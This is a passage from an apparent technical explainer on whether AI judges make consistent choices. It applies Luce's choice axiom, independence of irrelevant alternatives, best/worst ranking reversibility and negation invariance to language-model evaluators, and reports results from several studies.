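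Sampling noise also lowers the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, because the researchers had to estimate those probabilities from repeated answers instead of reading them directly, as they could for the open models.

Training can make the odds more stable. Fine-tuning one Llama model with penalties for several kinds of inconsistency, including changed odds, raised the score from 0.59 to 0.80, but the share of transitive triads fell from 99.9% to 95.8%.

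### What a duplicate should do

Luce's model gives each option a positive strength v. The probability of picking A from a set S is

P(A from S) = v_A / (sum of the strengths of all options in S).

Under Luce's condition, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B is v_A / v_B, whatever else is in the set. Language models convert raw scores into token probabilities using a formula of the same form. They can still violate Luce's condition, because adding an option changes the prompt, which can change the raw scores of the other options.

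In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that Luce's model has a problem with duplicate options. In the version best known from transport research, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and then a blue bus starts running on the same route. If all three options have the same strength, the model predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, although the blue bus offers nothing the red one didn't.

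Amos Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects avoids this. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, rules out every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Any feature that distinguishes the car from one bus also distinguishes it from the other, so the two buses are kept or ruled out together and the commuter still drives half the time.

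| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, according to Luce | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, according to elimination by aspects | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Under Luce's model, adding the blue bus lowers the log-odds of choosing the car over a bus of either color by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and leaves the log-odds of choosing the car over the red bus unchanged. Elimination by aspects predicts that the log-odds of choosing the car over the red bus rise by the same amount, while those of choosing the car over a bus of either color stay constant.

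A changed ratio therefore does not prove that a judge is incoherent. A mixture of orderings would also produce the bottom row of the table if the car came first in half of them and each bus came first in a quarter.

The most frequent pick can change for the same harmless reason. Suppose a judge picks B over A 60% of the time. If a copy of B is added and the two split that share evenly, A gets 40% and each version of B gets 30%, so A becomes the most frequent pick. This matters when a developer generates many candidate answers with one model, because several may be near-copies of the best one.

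### Similarity, attraction and compromise

People's choices also depend on the option set in ways that duplicates do not explain. Suppose answer A scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and answer B scores 5 for accuracy and 7 for clarity. The table shows three ways a third answer, C, could change the choice between them.

| Effect | Accuracy and clarity of C | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 7.1 and 4.9 | C takes more choices from A than from B |
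| Attraction | 6 and 4 | A gains, because it beats C on both scores and B does not |
| Compromise | 9 and 3 | A gains, because it is now the middle option |

Attraction and compromise effects interest marketers because a shop can change what people buy by changing what else is on the shelf. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested whether language models that imitate individual consumers can predict choices in situations designed to produce these effects.

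The similarity and attraction effects change A's share of choices in opposite directions. Adding an option similar to A reduces that share if the new option is about as good as A, but can increase it if the new option is clearly worse. A tester therefore needs to know how good the added option is, as well as how similar it is to A.

The attraction effect can also violate regularity, a weaker rule than Luce's, which requires that adding an option never raise the probability of picking an existing one. Every fixed mixture of orderings satisfies regularity, because an ordering that puts A first in a large set also puts it first in any smaller set that contains it. If adding C raises the probability of picking A from 50% to 60%, no fixed mixture of orderings can explain the change.

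### When an added option is a reason to change

Some violations are reasonable because the option set itself matters, as for the diner who switched from salmon to steak. Sen gives two other examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In one, a person would rather stay for tea with a distant acquaintance than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the offer reveals something about the host. In the other, a polite guest leaves the last apple in a basket but would take it if there were two. The second apple gives the guest no new information, but it means that taking the first no longer breaks the rule against taking the last one.

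Both people violate contraction consistency for good reasons. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without considering the chooser's aims or values. For AI judges, the prompt usually supplies the aim. If the aim is to find the most original answer, a judge should rank an answer lower when another answer makes the same point.

A test of independence should therefore use a criterion that applies to each option separately, such as the number of factual errors. The added option should also carry no information about the others. An exact copy of an existing option meets this requirement, and an answer about an unrelated subject nearly meets it.

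A stricter control would show the same three answers in every prompt and change only which of them the judge may choose. The judge would then have the same information each time, so any change in how it ranks A and B would come from whether C can be chosen.

### Removing the effects of position and chance

Adding an option can also change the positions of the others. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the judge gives the first option a bonus of 1 nat. In the list [A, B], the judge favours A over B by odds of 2.7 to 1. In the list [C, A, B], the odds between A and B are even. C changes the odds only by taking first place. A tester can prevent this by always listing C last and averaging the results with A before B and with B before A. Averaging over all six orders of the three options also works.

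Chance makes the measured shifts too large, because a judge's probabilities can differ between two identical requests. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, correct for this by asking about every option set twice. For each item they calculate

d² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2,

where d is the measured shift in log-odds when they add an option, n₃ is the difference between the two runs with three options, and n₂ is the difference between the two runs with two.

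The correction works because d contains one random error from the two-option question and one from the three-option question, so d² is too large, on average, by the sum of the two error variances. The difference between two identical runs, n₂ or n₃, contains two errors of the same kind, so its square averages twice the variance of that error. Half of n₃² plus half of n₂² therefore equals, on average, the excess in d².

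If adding an option has no effect and each error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the root-mean-square (RMS) measured shift is still 0.14 nats. After the correction, the average squared shift is zero. Rajput and colleagues tested a simpler method, which subtracts the average size of the noise from the average size of the shift. With this method, they still measured an effect in simulated data that had none.

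### Adding one option to JEV's list

Rajput and colleagues used this correction to test JEV, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and fixed the test items and analysis code before collecting the data. The study took 299,463 calls and cost $6.79.

JEV had to choose the right label for a short text. The texts came from BANKING77 (77 kinds of bank customer query), CLINC150 (150 kinds of request to a digital assistant) and AG News (four news topics). For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that JEV had given the highest probability in an earlier run. The analysis of shifts covers the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which both labels had received a probability of at least 5%. The task has right answers, so the results may not carry over to judgments of style or taste.

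The table shows the results of adding a third label. The RMS shifts exclude noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The last column is the average shift towards the correct label when the new label came last.

| Added label | BANKING77, RMS shift | CLINC150, RMS shift | Average shift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
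| Similar to the correct label, A | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label, B | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

All ten shifts were statistically significant. Even a label from an unrelated subject changed the odds between A and B, although JEV gave it at most 0.1% of the probability. Taking probability from A and B proportionally could not have caused this, because that would leave their ratio unchanged.

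A shift of 0.3 nats changes a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76, which matters to a program that acts only above a fixed threshold, but it rarely changes the top choice. In BANKING77, adding the paraphrase changed the top choice on 15% of all texts and adding a different label changed it on 5% to 6%, but accuracy barely changed. Repeating an identical call changed the top choice on about 1%.

Adding a label similar to B lowered B's probability and so helped A, as the similarity effect predicts. Rajput and colleagues reject the opposite prediction, that the new label would make B more attractive. But the attraction effect requires an added option that is clearly worse than the one it resembles, and they chose labels only for their similarity. They leave a direct test of attraction and compromise to future work.

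Some of the effects were larger when the added option came first. The average shift from a label similar to B rose from 0.10 to 0.18 nats, and the shift from the paraphrase rose from 0.36 to 0.57, even though A and B appeared equally often in each order.

Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moving their wording into descriptions did not weaken the effect. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.001, so a longer request alone does not explain the shifts. JEV's score for each option seems to depend on the other options on its list.

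### A paraphrase instead of an exact copy

Adding a paraphrase of B tests the two theories about duplicates. The table gives average probabilities for BANKING77 and CLINC150 with the paraphrase listed last. The predictions are calculated from the probabilities in the top row.

| | Correct label, A | Wrong label, B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| After, according to Luce | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
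| After, according to elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| After, as measured | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

A lost almost no share, so Luce's prediction fails badly. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the share it split with B, whereas elimination by aspects predicts half. The log-odds of A against B rose by 0.365 nats, about halfway between Luce's prediction of 0 and the 0.69 predicted by elimination by aspects. The log-odds of A against B and the paraphrase combined fell by 0.11 nats, much closer to the 0 predicted by elimination by aspects than to Luce's −0.69. Rajput and colleagues therefore classify the result as intermediate.

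The evidence against elimination by aspects is weaker than this verdict suggests, because a paraphrase is not an exact copy. Suitable feature weights are 0.656 for features that only A has, 0.296 for those B shares with its paraphrase, 0.048 for those unique to B and 0.025 for those unique to the paraphrase. With these weights, the theory predicts probabilities of 0.640 for A, 0.237 for B and 0.123 for the paraphrase, almost exactly the measured averages. The weights were chosen to fit, so the match does not confirm the theory, but the data rule it out only if B and its paraphrase have the same features. A test with exact copies would avoid this problem.

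### Longer lists

The shifts grow as the list gets longer. Rajput and colleagues kept A and B in the first two positions and added other labels until there were 255 options.

| Number of options | 4 | 32 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift, unrelated labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| RMS shift, mostly labels from the same dataset (nats) | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

A shift of 1 nat lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.46 or raises it to 0.86. With 255 options, the unrelated labels also moved the odds against the correct label by an average of 0.31 nats and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

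Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found the same kind of dependence in Laya, a small open model that also returns a probability for each option. They tested the released version and one they had fine-tuned, using synthetic texts labelled by a language model and adding wrong options one at a time to each text's list. Each time the number of options doubled, the log-odds of the correct option against a fixed wrong one rose by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released version and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in the fine-tuned one.

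These figures describe raw scores, before Laya's software divides them by a temperature. In the released version, the temperature is 1.91 with two options and 1.00 with six to ten. The same raw gap of 3.6 between two options therefore gives odds of 6.6 to 1 in a pair and 37 to 1 in a list of ten. This temperature setting can break the constant ratio without changing the order of any two options.

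Khan and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned version moves more than the released one, but the fine-tuned version's initial raw gaps were about five times as large. For questions about which human resources department should handle a request, the gap grew by 34% in the fine-tuned version and 19% in the released one. For questions about the topic of a support ticket, it grew by 9% in the fine-tuned version and 13% in the released one. As with Gemma and Llama, the comparison depends partly on the scale of the scores.

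Laya shifted toward the correct option, while JEV shifted away from it when the list contained many unrelated labels. Two differences between the studies could explain this. Khan and colleagues compared the correct option with a randomly chosen wrong option rather than the strongest wrong one, and all the options added in the 12-option questions came from the same set of labels.

They also tested whether answers about pairs predict the choice from a full list. If IIA holds, the correct option should be chosen from the full list exactly when it beats each wrong option in a pair. With 12 to 24 options, the share of texts on which the correct option was chosen from the full list was within 4.7 percentage points of the share on which it beat every wrong option in a pair. But the probabilities calculated from the pairs differed from the actual full-list probabilities by 9 to 23 points on average.

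Despite the close match in accuracy, full lists and pairwise comparisons sometimes gave different answers for the same text. In 22% to 38% of the errors on full lists, the correct option had won every pairwise comparison, including the one against the option the model picked from the list. Display order may explain some of these reversals. In a separate test with 12 options shown in 24 random orders, the released version changed its answer on 31% of texts, while a version trained with shuffled options did so on 11%.

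Accuracy also fell more slowly than predicted by the simplest form of Luce's model, in which all wrong options are equally strong and the odds of a correct answer are inversely proportional to the number of wrong options. Under that model, a judge that is 95% accurate with two options would be 63% accurate with 12. Khan and colleagues found that the log-odds of a correct answer fell only 0.68 to 0.88 times as fast. At a rate of 0.75, accuracy with 12 options would be 76%. Wrong options of unequal strength would also slow the decline, so this does not by itself violate IIA. Their rule predicted accuracy well on three of their four sets of questions, one of which had up to 24 options. On the fourth, a mixed set of 35 labels, it was off by 5 to 11 percentage points on average with 16 or more options.

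### Scoring each option separately

A judge that scores every option without seeing the others satisfies IIA automatically. Rajput and colleagues tried this by asking JEV a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding up to 126 other labels then changed the odds between A and B by no more than 0.02 nats. But the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label JEV picked from a list. With 128 options the difference was 15.6 points.

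Results from two other models on the contested texts also suggest that independence and accuracy can conflict. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then rescales the scores. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the researchers put all the options in the prompt and read the probability the model assigned to each option's name.

| Model | RMS shift from one added option (nats) | Accuracy, 2 options | Accuracy, 255 options, unrelated labels added |
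|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.20–0.52 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than JEV with two options but less accurate with 255. When every option has its own score, each irrelevant option takes some of the probability. Rajput and colleagues recommend using the full list to pick an answer, and asking separate yes-or-no questions when a score must mean the same thing on different lists.

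### Reversals in rankings

The direct way to test whether a judge keeps two options in the same order is to count how often they change places. Tripathi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B this way, using sets of four answers (A, B, C and D) to the same prompt. They showed each judge A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B had reversed.

| Position of the third answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
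|---|---|---|
| After A and B | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Before A and B | 17.0% | 13.5% |

Replacing C with D doesn't change the length of the list or the positions of A and B. But the test can miss effects that C and D share, because it doesn't compare either list with A and B alone.

Reversals were more common when the third answer came first. This may be because Llama processes text from left to right, so an answer at the start can affect how it represents A and B, while one at the end can affect only what it does with them afterwards. Tripathi and colleagues do not describe repeating runs with the same three answers, so some reversals may be due to chance.

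The same two models violated transitivity at similar rates, 10.8% and 7.6%. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports a much larger difference between the criteria in a test of film recommendations. The table gives the range for four small models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini.

| Condition | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| IIA | 30–59% |
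| Sen's α | 37–65% |
| Sen's β | 4–6% |

Upadhyay concludes that these models are much less consistent across option sets than across pairs. The raw rates exaggerate the difference because some conditions are easier to violate by chance. With three options, random answers would violate transitivity 25% of the time and α 75% of the time. The low violation rate for β may also be weak evidence of consistency, since β applies only when a model treats at least two options as equally good.

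Part of the high rate of IIA violations could come from display order or near-ties. Bito and colleagues found that shuffling lists of films or books, without adding or removing anything, changed how three similar models ranked 15% to 21% of pairs.

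## Asking for the worst instead of the best

A tester can also keep the same options and reverse the question, asking which of two answers is worse or requesting a list with the worst first. If the judge's ranking doesn't reverse too, discarding the worst answers may leave a developer with different answers than keeping the best would.

### Preference or instruction

A judge can answer "which is worse?" wrongly because its preference has changed, because it overlooked the word "worse", or because it chose by position. Asking both "which is better?" and "which is worse?" in both display orders distinguishes some of these causes. The table shows which option each of four simple judges would name.

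| Judge | Better? A shown first | Better? B shown first | Worse? A shown first | Worse? B shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A and follows the instruction | A | A | B | B |
| Prefers A but overlooks "worse" | A | A | A | A |
| Always names the first option | A | B | A | B |
| Ranks the first option higher and follows the instruction | A | B | B | A |

The judge in the last row passes the reversal test in each display order, although it has no preference between A and B. A reversal test therefore needs a swap test alongside it.

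The answers in the second row are ambiguous. A judge would also name A all four times if it understood both questions but looked for strengths when asked for the better option and for flaws when asked for the worse one. The tester can check whether the judge understands the instruction by asking questions with objective answers, such as which of 17 and 42 is larger and which is smaller. A judge that fails on numbers is not following the instruction. Passing is weaker evidence, because a judge may more easily overlook a word like "worse" after two long essays. Asking which of the same two essays is longer and which is shorter is a closer control.

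Worst-first lists can also fail because "1" could mean either the best option or the worst. People confuse the two as well. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) describes a widely studied set of sushi rankings that was first released with low numbers for the least preferred items. A later correction gave low numbers to the most preferred, so rankings built from the earlier version were backwards. A prompt can avoid the problem by asking the judge to label the ends of its list "best" and "worst".

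If the tester has choice probabilities, they can summarise the four answers with two numbers. Let g be the log-odds of naming A as better, and h the log-odds of naming B as worse, each averaged over both display orders so that a constant position bonus cancels. If reversing the question leaves the judge's preference unchanged, h = g, whereas a judge that overlooks "worse" and always answers as if asked which is better has h = −g. If h is positive but smaller than g, the judge still prefers A, but its answers to the reversed question are less decisive.

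### Negation invariance in older models

Liu and colleagues call the pairwise test negation invariance. They score a judge by the share of ordered pairs on which it gives opposite answers to the original and the reversed question, with the items shown in the same order. They tested ten models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V2, so the results describe judges that newer models have since replaced.

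The models judged which of two summaries was more coherent or less coherent, which of two documents was more relevant or less relevant to a search query, and whether one event in a story happened later or earlier than another.

| Task | Average score (%) | Lowest | Highest | Average with written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 70.7 | 48.9 (Llama-3-8B) | 84.9 (DeepSeek-V2) | 63.7 |
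| Documents | 78.1 | 39.4 (Phi-3-mini) | 89.2 (DeepSeek-V2) | 73.0 |
| Events | 72.2 | 49.7 (Llama-2-7B) | 91.1 (DeepSeek-V2) | 76.3 |

Noise alone cannot push the expected score below 50%, for the same reason that it cannot push a flip rate above 50%. Phi-3-mini's 39.4% on documents therefore has some other cause. Position bias is one possible cause, because a judge that always answers "A" scores zero. Likewise, the event questions call for "yes" or "no", so a judge that always says "yes" scores zero.

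Position bias alone probably does not explain Llama-3-8B's low score on summaries. The model changed its verdict on 23.9% of pairs when the display order was swapped, but it failed the reversed question 51.1% of the time. If its position bias was equally strong under both questions, it accounts for less than half of the failures. The model may often have ignored the word "worse", or its position bias may have been stronger under the reversed question. A swap test on the reversed question would distinguish the two explanations.

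A high negation score can also mislead. When Phi-3-mini wrote out its reasoning about documents, its negation score rose from 39.4% to 80.5%, but the share of pairs with the same winner in both display orders fell from 55.5% to 47.8%. It reversed its answer correctly on most pairs, but its preference changed with the display order on more than half of them. The last row of the first table describes a judge like this.

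Across the ten models and three tasks, reasoning raised the negation score in 14 cases and lowered it in 16, but it almost always lowered transitivity.

A training experiment suggests that answering the reversed question is partly a separate skill. Liu and colleagues took comparisons of summaries, replaced contradictory labels with verdicts from a single estimated ranking, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the result.

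| Llama-3-8B | Transitivity (%) | Same winner after a swap (%) | Negation invariance (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Trained on consistent comparisons | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 70.1 |
| Trained on these and their reversed versions | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 69.7 |

The first kind of training made the model's preferences far more stable but did not help with the reversed question. Adding reversed examples helped, and not because it doubled the amount of training data. When the researchers cut both training sets to the same smaller size, the reversed examples still raised the negation score from 61.7% to 84.5%. In many of the original failures, the model therefore probably mishandled the wording rather than changed its preference.

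### Building a ranking from the top or the bottom

For lists of three or more options, chance creates a further difficulty. Suppose a judge ranks options by successive Luce choices. It first chooses a best option, with each option's probability of being chosen proportional to its strength, then removes that option and repeats the process with the rest. Language models write a list one entry at a time, so this is a natural simple model of how they rank.

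If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the judge picks A first with probability 3/6 and then B over C with probability 2/3. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 1/3.

The worst-first version inverts the strengths to 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the weakest option is the most likely to be named worst. The judge names C as worst with probability 1/(1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 6/11, then names B as worse than A with probability (1/2)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 3/5. The same ranking now has probability 18/55, slightly less than 1/3. The table gives all six rankings, written from best to worst.

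| Ranking | Built best first (%) | Built worst first (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.3 | 32.7 | −0.6 |
| A, C, B | 16.7 | 20.5 | +3.8 |
| B, A, C | 25.0 | 21.8 | −3.2 |
| B, C, A | 8.3 | 12.1 | +3.8 |
| C, A, B | 10.0 | 6.8 | −3.2 |
| C, B, A | 6.7 | 6.1 | −0.6 |

The pairwise probabilities are the same in both columns, and only the full rankings differ. The judge ranks A above B 60% of the time, A above C 75% of the time and B above C 67% of the time.

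No other choice of strengths removes the difference. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, sets out a theorem by Block and Marschak from 1960, which extends a result that Luce published in 1959. It considers three assumptions about someone who ranks options in both directions:

- Within each direction, the probability of choosing an option from a set equals the probability of ranking it ahead of the others in that set.
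- A ranking results from a series of independent choices.
- Rankings that express the same order have the same probability in both directions.

With three or more options, all three assumptions can hold only if the person is completely indifferent. With exactly three, the person then chooses each option a third of the time and produces each ranking a sixth of the time.

The proof is short. The first two assumptions imply that the choices in each direction follow Luce's model, with one set of strengths for "best" and another for "worst". Applied to pairs, the third assumption makes the second set the inverse of the first. Applied to the ranking A, B, C, it then requires

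v_B² = v_A × v_C,

so the square of the middle option's strength must equal the product of the other two. The same condition has to hold whichever option is in the middle, which is possible only if all the strengths are equal. In the example, the ranking A, B, C nearly meets the condition, with 4 on one side and 3 on the other, and its probability barely changes. The ranking A, C, B misses it by far more, with 1 against 6.

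Luce's original result concerned single choices. Yellott (1977) explains in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that it applies to a person who gives each option a fixed value plus random noise, then names the option with the largest total as best and the one with the smallest as worst. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, the best and worst choices cannot both follow Luce's model, whatever the noise distribution, unless the person is indifferent.

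### Why symmetric noise is reversible

Yellott traced the paradox to the shape of the noise. Luce's model is equivalent to giving each option a score equal to the logarithm of its strength, adding independent noise from the double exponential distribution, and picking the largest total. This distribution has a longer tail on the high side. Picking the smallest total is the same as flipping every sign and picking the largest, but flipping the signs also moves the long tail to the low side. Choices of the worst option therefore follow a different model from choices of the best.

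Symmetric noise, such as the normal distribution, avoids the problem because flipping its sign leaves the distribution unchanged. Suppose the judge ranks A, B, C when

m_A + X_A > m_B + X_B > m_C + X_C,

where m is an option's score and X its noise. Multiplying everything by −1 reverses the inequalities:

−m_C − X_C > −m_B − X_B > −m_A − X_A.

If the noise terms are independent and symmetric, replacing each −X with a fresh X does not change the probability. The last line then describes a judge that ranks worst first by using the scores −m and drawing new noise. This judge produces C, B, A exactly as often as the first judge produces A, B, C.

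Symmetry is sufficient for reversibility but not necessary. Yellott constructed an asymmetric distribution that is reversible for three options but not for four, and proved that no asymmetric distribution is reversible for every number of options. *Choosing to Rank* gives the Mallows model as an example of a different kind of reversible model. It has one central ranking, and other rankings are less likely the further they are from it. Reversing the central ranking reverses the whole distribution.

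For three options, Yellott's computer search found that the two directions never differ by more than 5 percentage points on any ranking, a gap he considered practically impossible to detect in an experiment. The gap is easier to detect with a language model because it can answer the same question thousands of times. For the ranking A, C, B in the example, about 1,650 answers in each direction would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of this size would not show that the judge had changed its preferences.

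Pairs are simpler to interpret. If each option has one score and the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, the probability of naming A as better should equal the probability of naming B as worse. This is because the difference between two such noise terms is always symmetric, even if the noise itself is not.

### Noise and exact matches

Random variation affects exact-match tests much more than the direction of ranking does. If the judge with strengths 3, 2 and 1 ranks the options once in each direction, the second list is the exact reverse of the first only 21.9% of the time. If it answers the same question twice, the two rankings are identical 22.1% of the time on average. A tester who reported only the first figure would conclude that the judge fails to reverse its ranking in 78% of cases, although almost all of those mismatches are due to random variation.

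The two lists can differ even when the judge has strong preferences. With strengths of 100, 10 and 1, the judge prefers each option to the next by odds of 10 to 1, but the lists match only 69% of the time.

A tester should compare the match rate between the two directions with the match rate between repeated answers to the same question. Zhao and colleagues reported exact reversals for 28% to 45% of their four-option lists, without this baseline. At temperature zero, the repeats need a different display order or wording. Yagubyan's measured flip rates suggest that close options need the most repeats. Counting how many pairs keep their order is also more informative than requiring the whole list to match, because swapping two neighbouring options is enough to prevent an exact match.

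### Naming the best and worst together

Some researchers now ask for both ends of a ranking in one answer. In best–worst scaling, the judge sees a small set, usually of four options, and names the best and the worst. Each option appears in several sets, and its score is

(times named best − times named worst) / number of appearances.

*CHEER-Ekman* (2025) used language models in this way to find which sentences most and least represented an emotion. It describes one answer about four sentences as equivalent to six pairwise comparisons, but the answer gives only five, because it doesn't rank the two middle sentences. The proportion of pairs ranked falls quickly as sets grow, to 13 of 28 for eight options. *CHEER-Ekman* found a clear upper limit to the set sizes that worked well.

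Human judges also use the format. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which studies excessive praise by language models, used 718 such comparisons by annotators to score how intense the praise in different sentences was. It then used these scores as the standard for testing how well language models rate praise.

Data from best–worst scaling can test reversibility if the best and worst answers are scored separately, since the usual score merges them. A tester can rank the options once by how often the judge named them best, and again by how rarely it named them worst. If the two rankings disagree by more than sampling error, the two questions measure different things or one is harder to answer. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), seven German-speaking postgraduates and several language models picked the best and worst of four texts,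 and the worst appeared easier to identify. The researchers attribute this to their data, and the best might be easier to identify with other texts.

The score also hides divided opinions. An option scores zero if the judge names it best in half of its sets and worst in the other half, but also if the judge never names it.

A stricter test is whether a single probability distribution over rankings could produce both the best and worst picks. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, derives conditions for this. Any such model implies that adding options can never raise the probability that the judge names A best and B worst. This condition is easy to check and parallels regularity for single picks.

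### Choosing and rejecting

People sometimes give answers that no single score per option can explain. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir asked people to decide a custody case between two parents. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent, and when asked who should be denied it, 55% named the same parent. These shares add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if the two questions were equivalent.

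Shafir's explanation was that people look for reasons to choose when they choose and reasons to reject when they reject, and the second parent provides more of both. Suppose this parent has five strengths and five flaws, and the average parent has none. If strengths count slightly more in choosing and flaws slightly more in rejecting, the second parent is both chosen and rejected more often.

The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated Shafir's eight scenarios with 1,026 people and reproduced the result in only two. Many Labs 2, a large replication project from 2018, found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's record of replication attempts, *Choosing versus rejecting*.

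In *Choosing rejecting and closely replicating 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) reply that several of the original attributes no longer seem as good or as bad as they did in 1993. When they updated the attributes, they reproduced the original findings. Their objection is reasonable, since the effect depends on what people regard as strengths and flaws. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers measure how people rate the attributes before running the test.

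*Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) compares the 1993 and 2021 results and argues for another explanation. It proposes that people respond more strongly to the differences between options when choosing than when rejecting. If 64% of people choose the second parent, and rejecting halves the log-odds, 43% would reject the same parent. The shares then add up to 107% without any change in which parent people prefer. This accentuation alone cannot bring the share who reject that parent above 50%, though, so it does not fully account for the 55% in Shafir's custody case unless some of that figure is sampling error.

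We can use g and h to tell the same two explanations apart in an AI judge. If the reversed question only shrinks the differences, h is smaller than g but has the same sign. If it leads the judge to use different reasons, h can become negative on pairs like the two parents, where one option has more strengths and more flaws, while staying positive on pairs where one option is simply better. A judge that overlooks the word "worse" would produce a negative h on both kinds of pair.

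## What passing the consistency tests does and does not show

A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes all four tests, provided it picks the shorter one when asked for the worse answer. Length puts the answers in a single order, which doesn't depend on how they are displayed or which other answers are present. The judge may still be wrong on most pairs, because the tests check only whether its verdicts fit some ranking. Six answers can be ranked in 720 ways without ties, and a judge can pass by following any of these rankings, including the exact reverse of the correct one.

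Accuracy benchmarks can expose a judge that always picks the longer answer. RewardBench limits the length of correct answers so that length won't give them away, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that this overcorrects. Always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs, so always picking the longer one is right on at most 40.3%.

Recent judges show little sign of such a simple rule. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with human votes. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in answer length was below 0.011 for every judge. The test used only one prompt, so length may matter more under other instructions.

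### Changes that a judge should notice

When ties are allowed, a judge can also pass the consistency tests by calling every pair a tie. All the options then rank equally, which is a valid weak order but contains no information about their quality.

Detecting this kind of failure requires changes that should affect the verdict. Chen and colleagues measure invariance, the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of relevant edits that change it. They prove that a judge can have any combination of the two scores. A high score on the swap test, which measures one form of invariance, therefore does not guarantee any level of sensitivity.

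In one experiment, seven AI judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the style. Others widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain by removing a word such as "may". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed them after 31.9% of the relevant ones. They changed their verdicts more often when the claim was wider than when it was more certain, by 12.1 percentage points.

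The judges did distinguish relevant edits from irrelevant ones, because a judge that reacted equally to both would have changed its verdict only 5.5% of the time. Their sensitivity was low partly because the researchers turned each judge's scores into verdicts with a cut-off that kept invariance at 90% or more. A looser cut-off would have raised sensitivity but lowered invariance.

### Consistency and accuracy across judges

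If every pair has a correct winner, a judge that flips on a pair gets one of its two verdicts wrong, so a judge that flips on 30% of pairs is wrong at least 15% of the time. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, every circular triad contains at least one mistake. The tests can therefore prove that some verdicts are wrong, but passing them does not prove that any are right.

Because of this limit, consistent judges should tend to be more accurate. Feng and colleagues scored thirteen models on consistency measures of their own and on two benchmarks with labelled answers. The rank correlation between consistency and benchmark score was about 0.80 for the adversarial part of LLMBar and 0.88 to 0.89 for RewardBench 2. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

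More capable models may be better at both, but Liu and colleagues found a similar relationship within single models. They paraphrased each comparison prompt ten times. The versions that produced fewer flips generally also produced verdicts closer to people's. The relationship was stronger for Llama-3-8B than for Gemma-2-9B.

The relationship between consistency and accuracy has many exceptions. Across the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, the rank correlation between low position bias on MT-Bench and high accuracy on JudgeBench is about 0.6. GPT-5.4-mini had the fifth-lowest position bias but ranked sixteenth in accuracy. In Bito and colleagues' reranking experiment, the method with the best recommendations gave the least consistent rankings.

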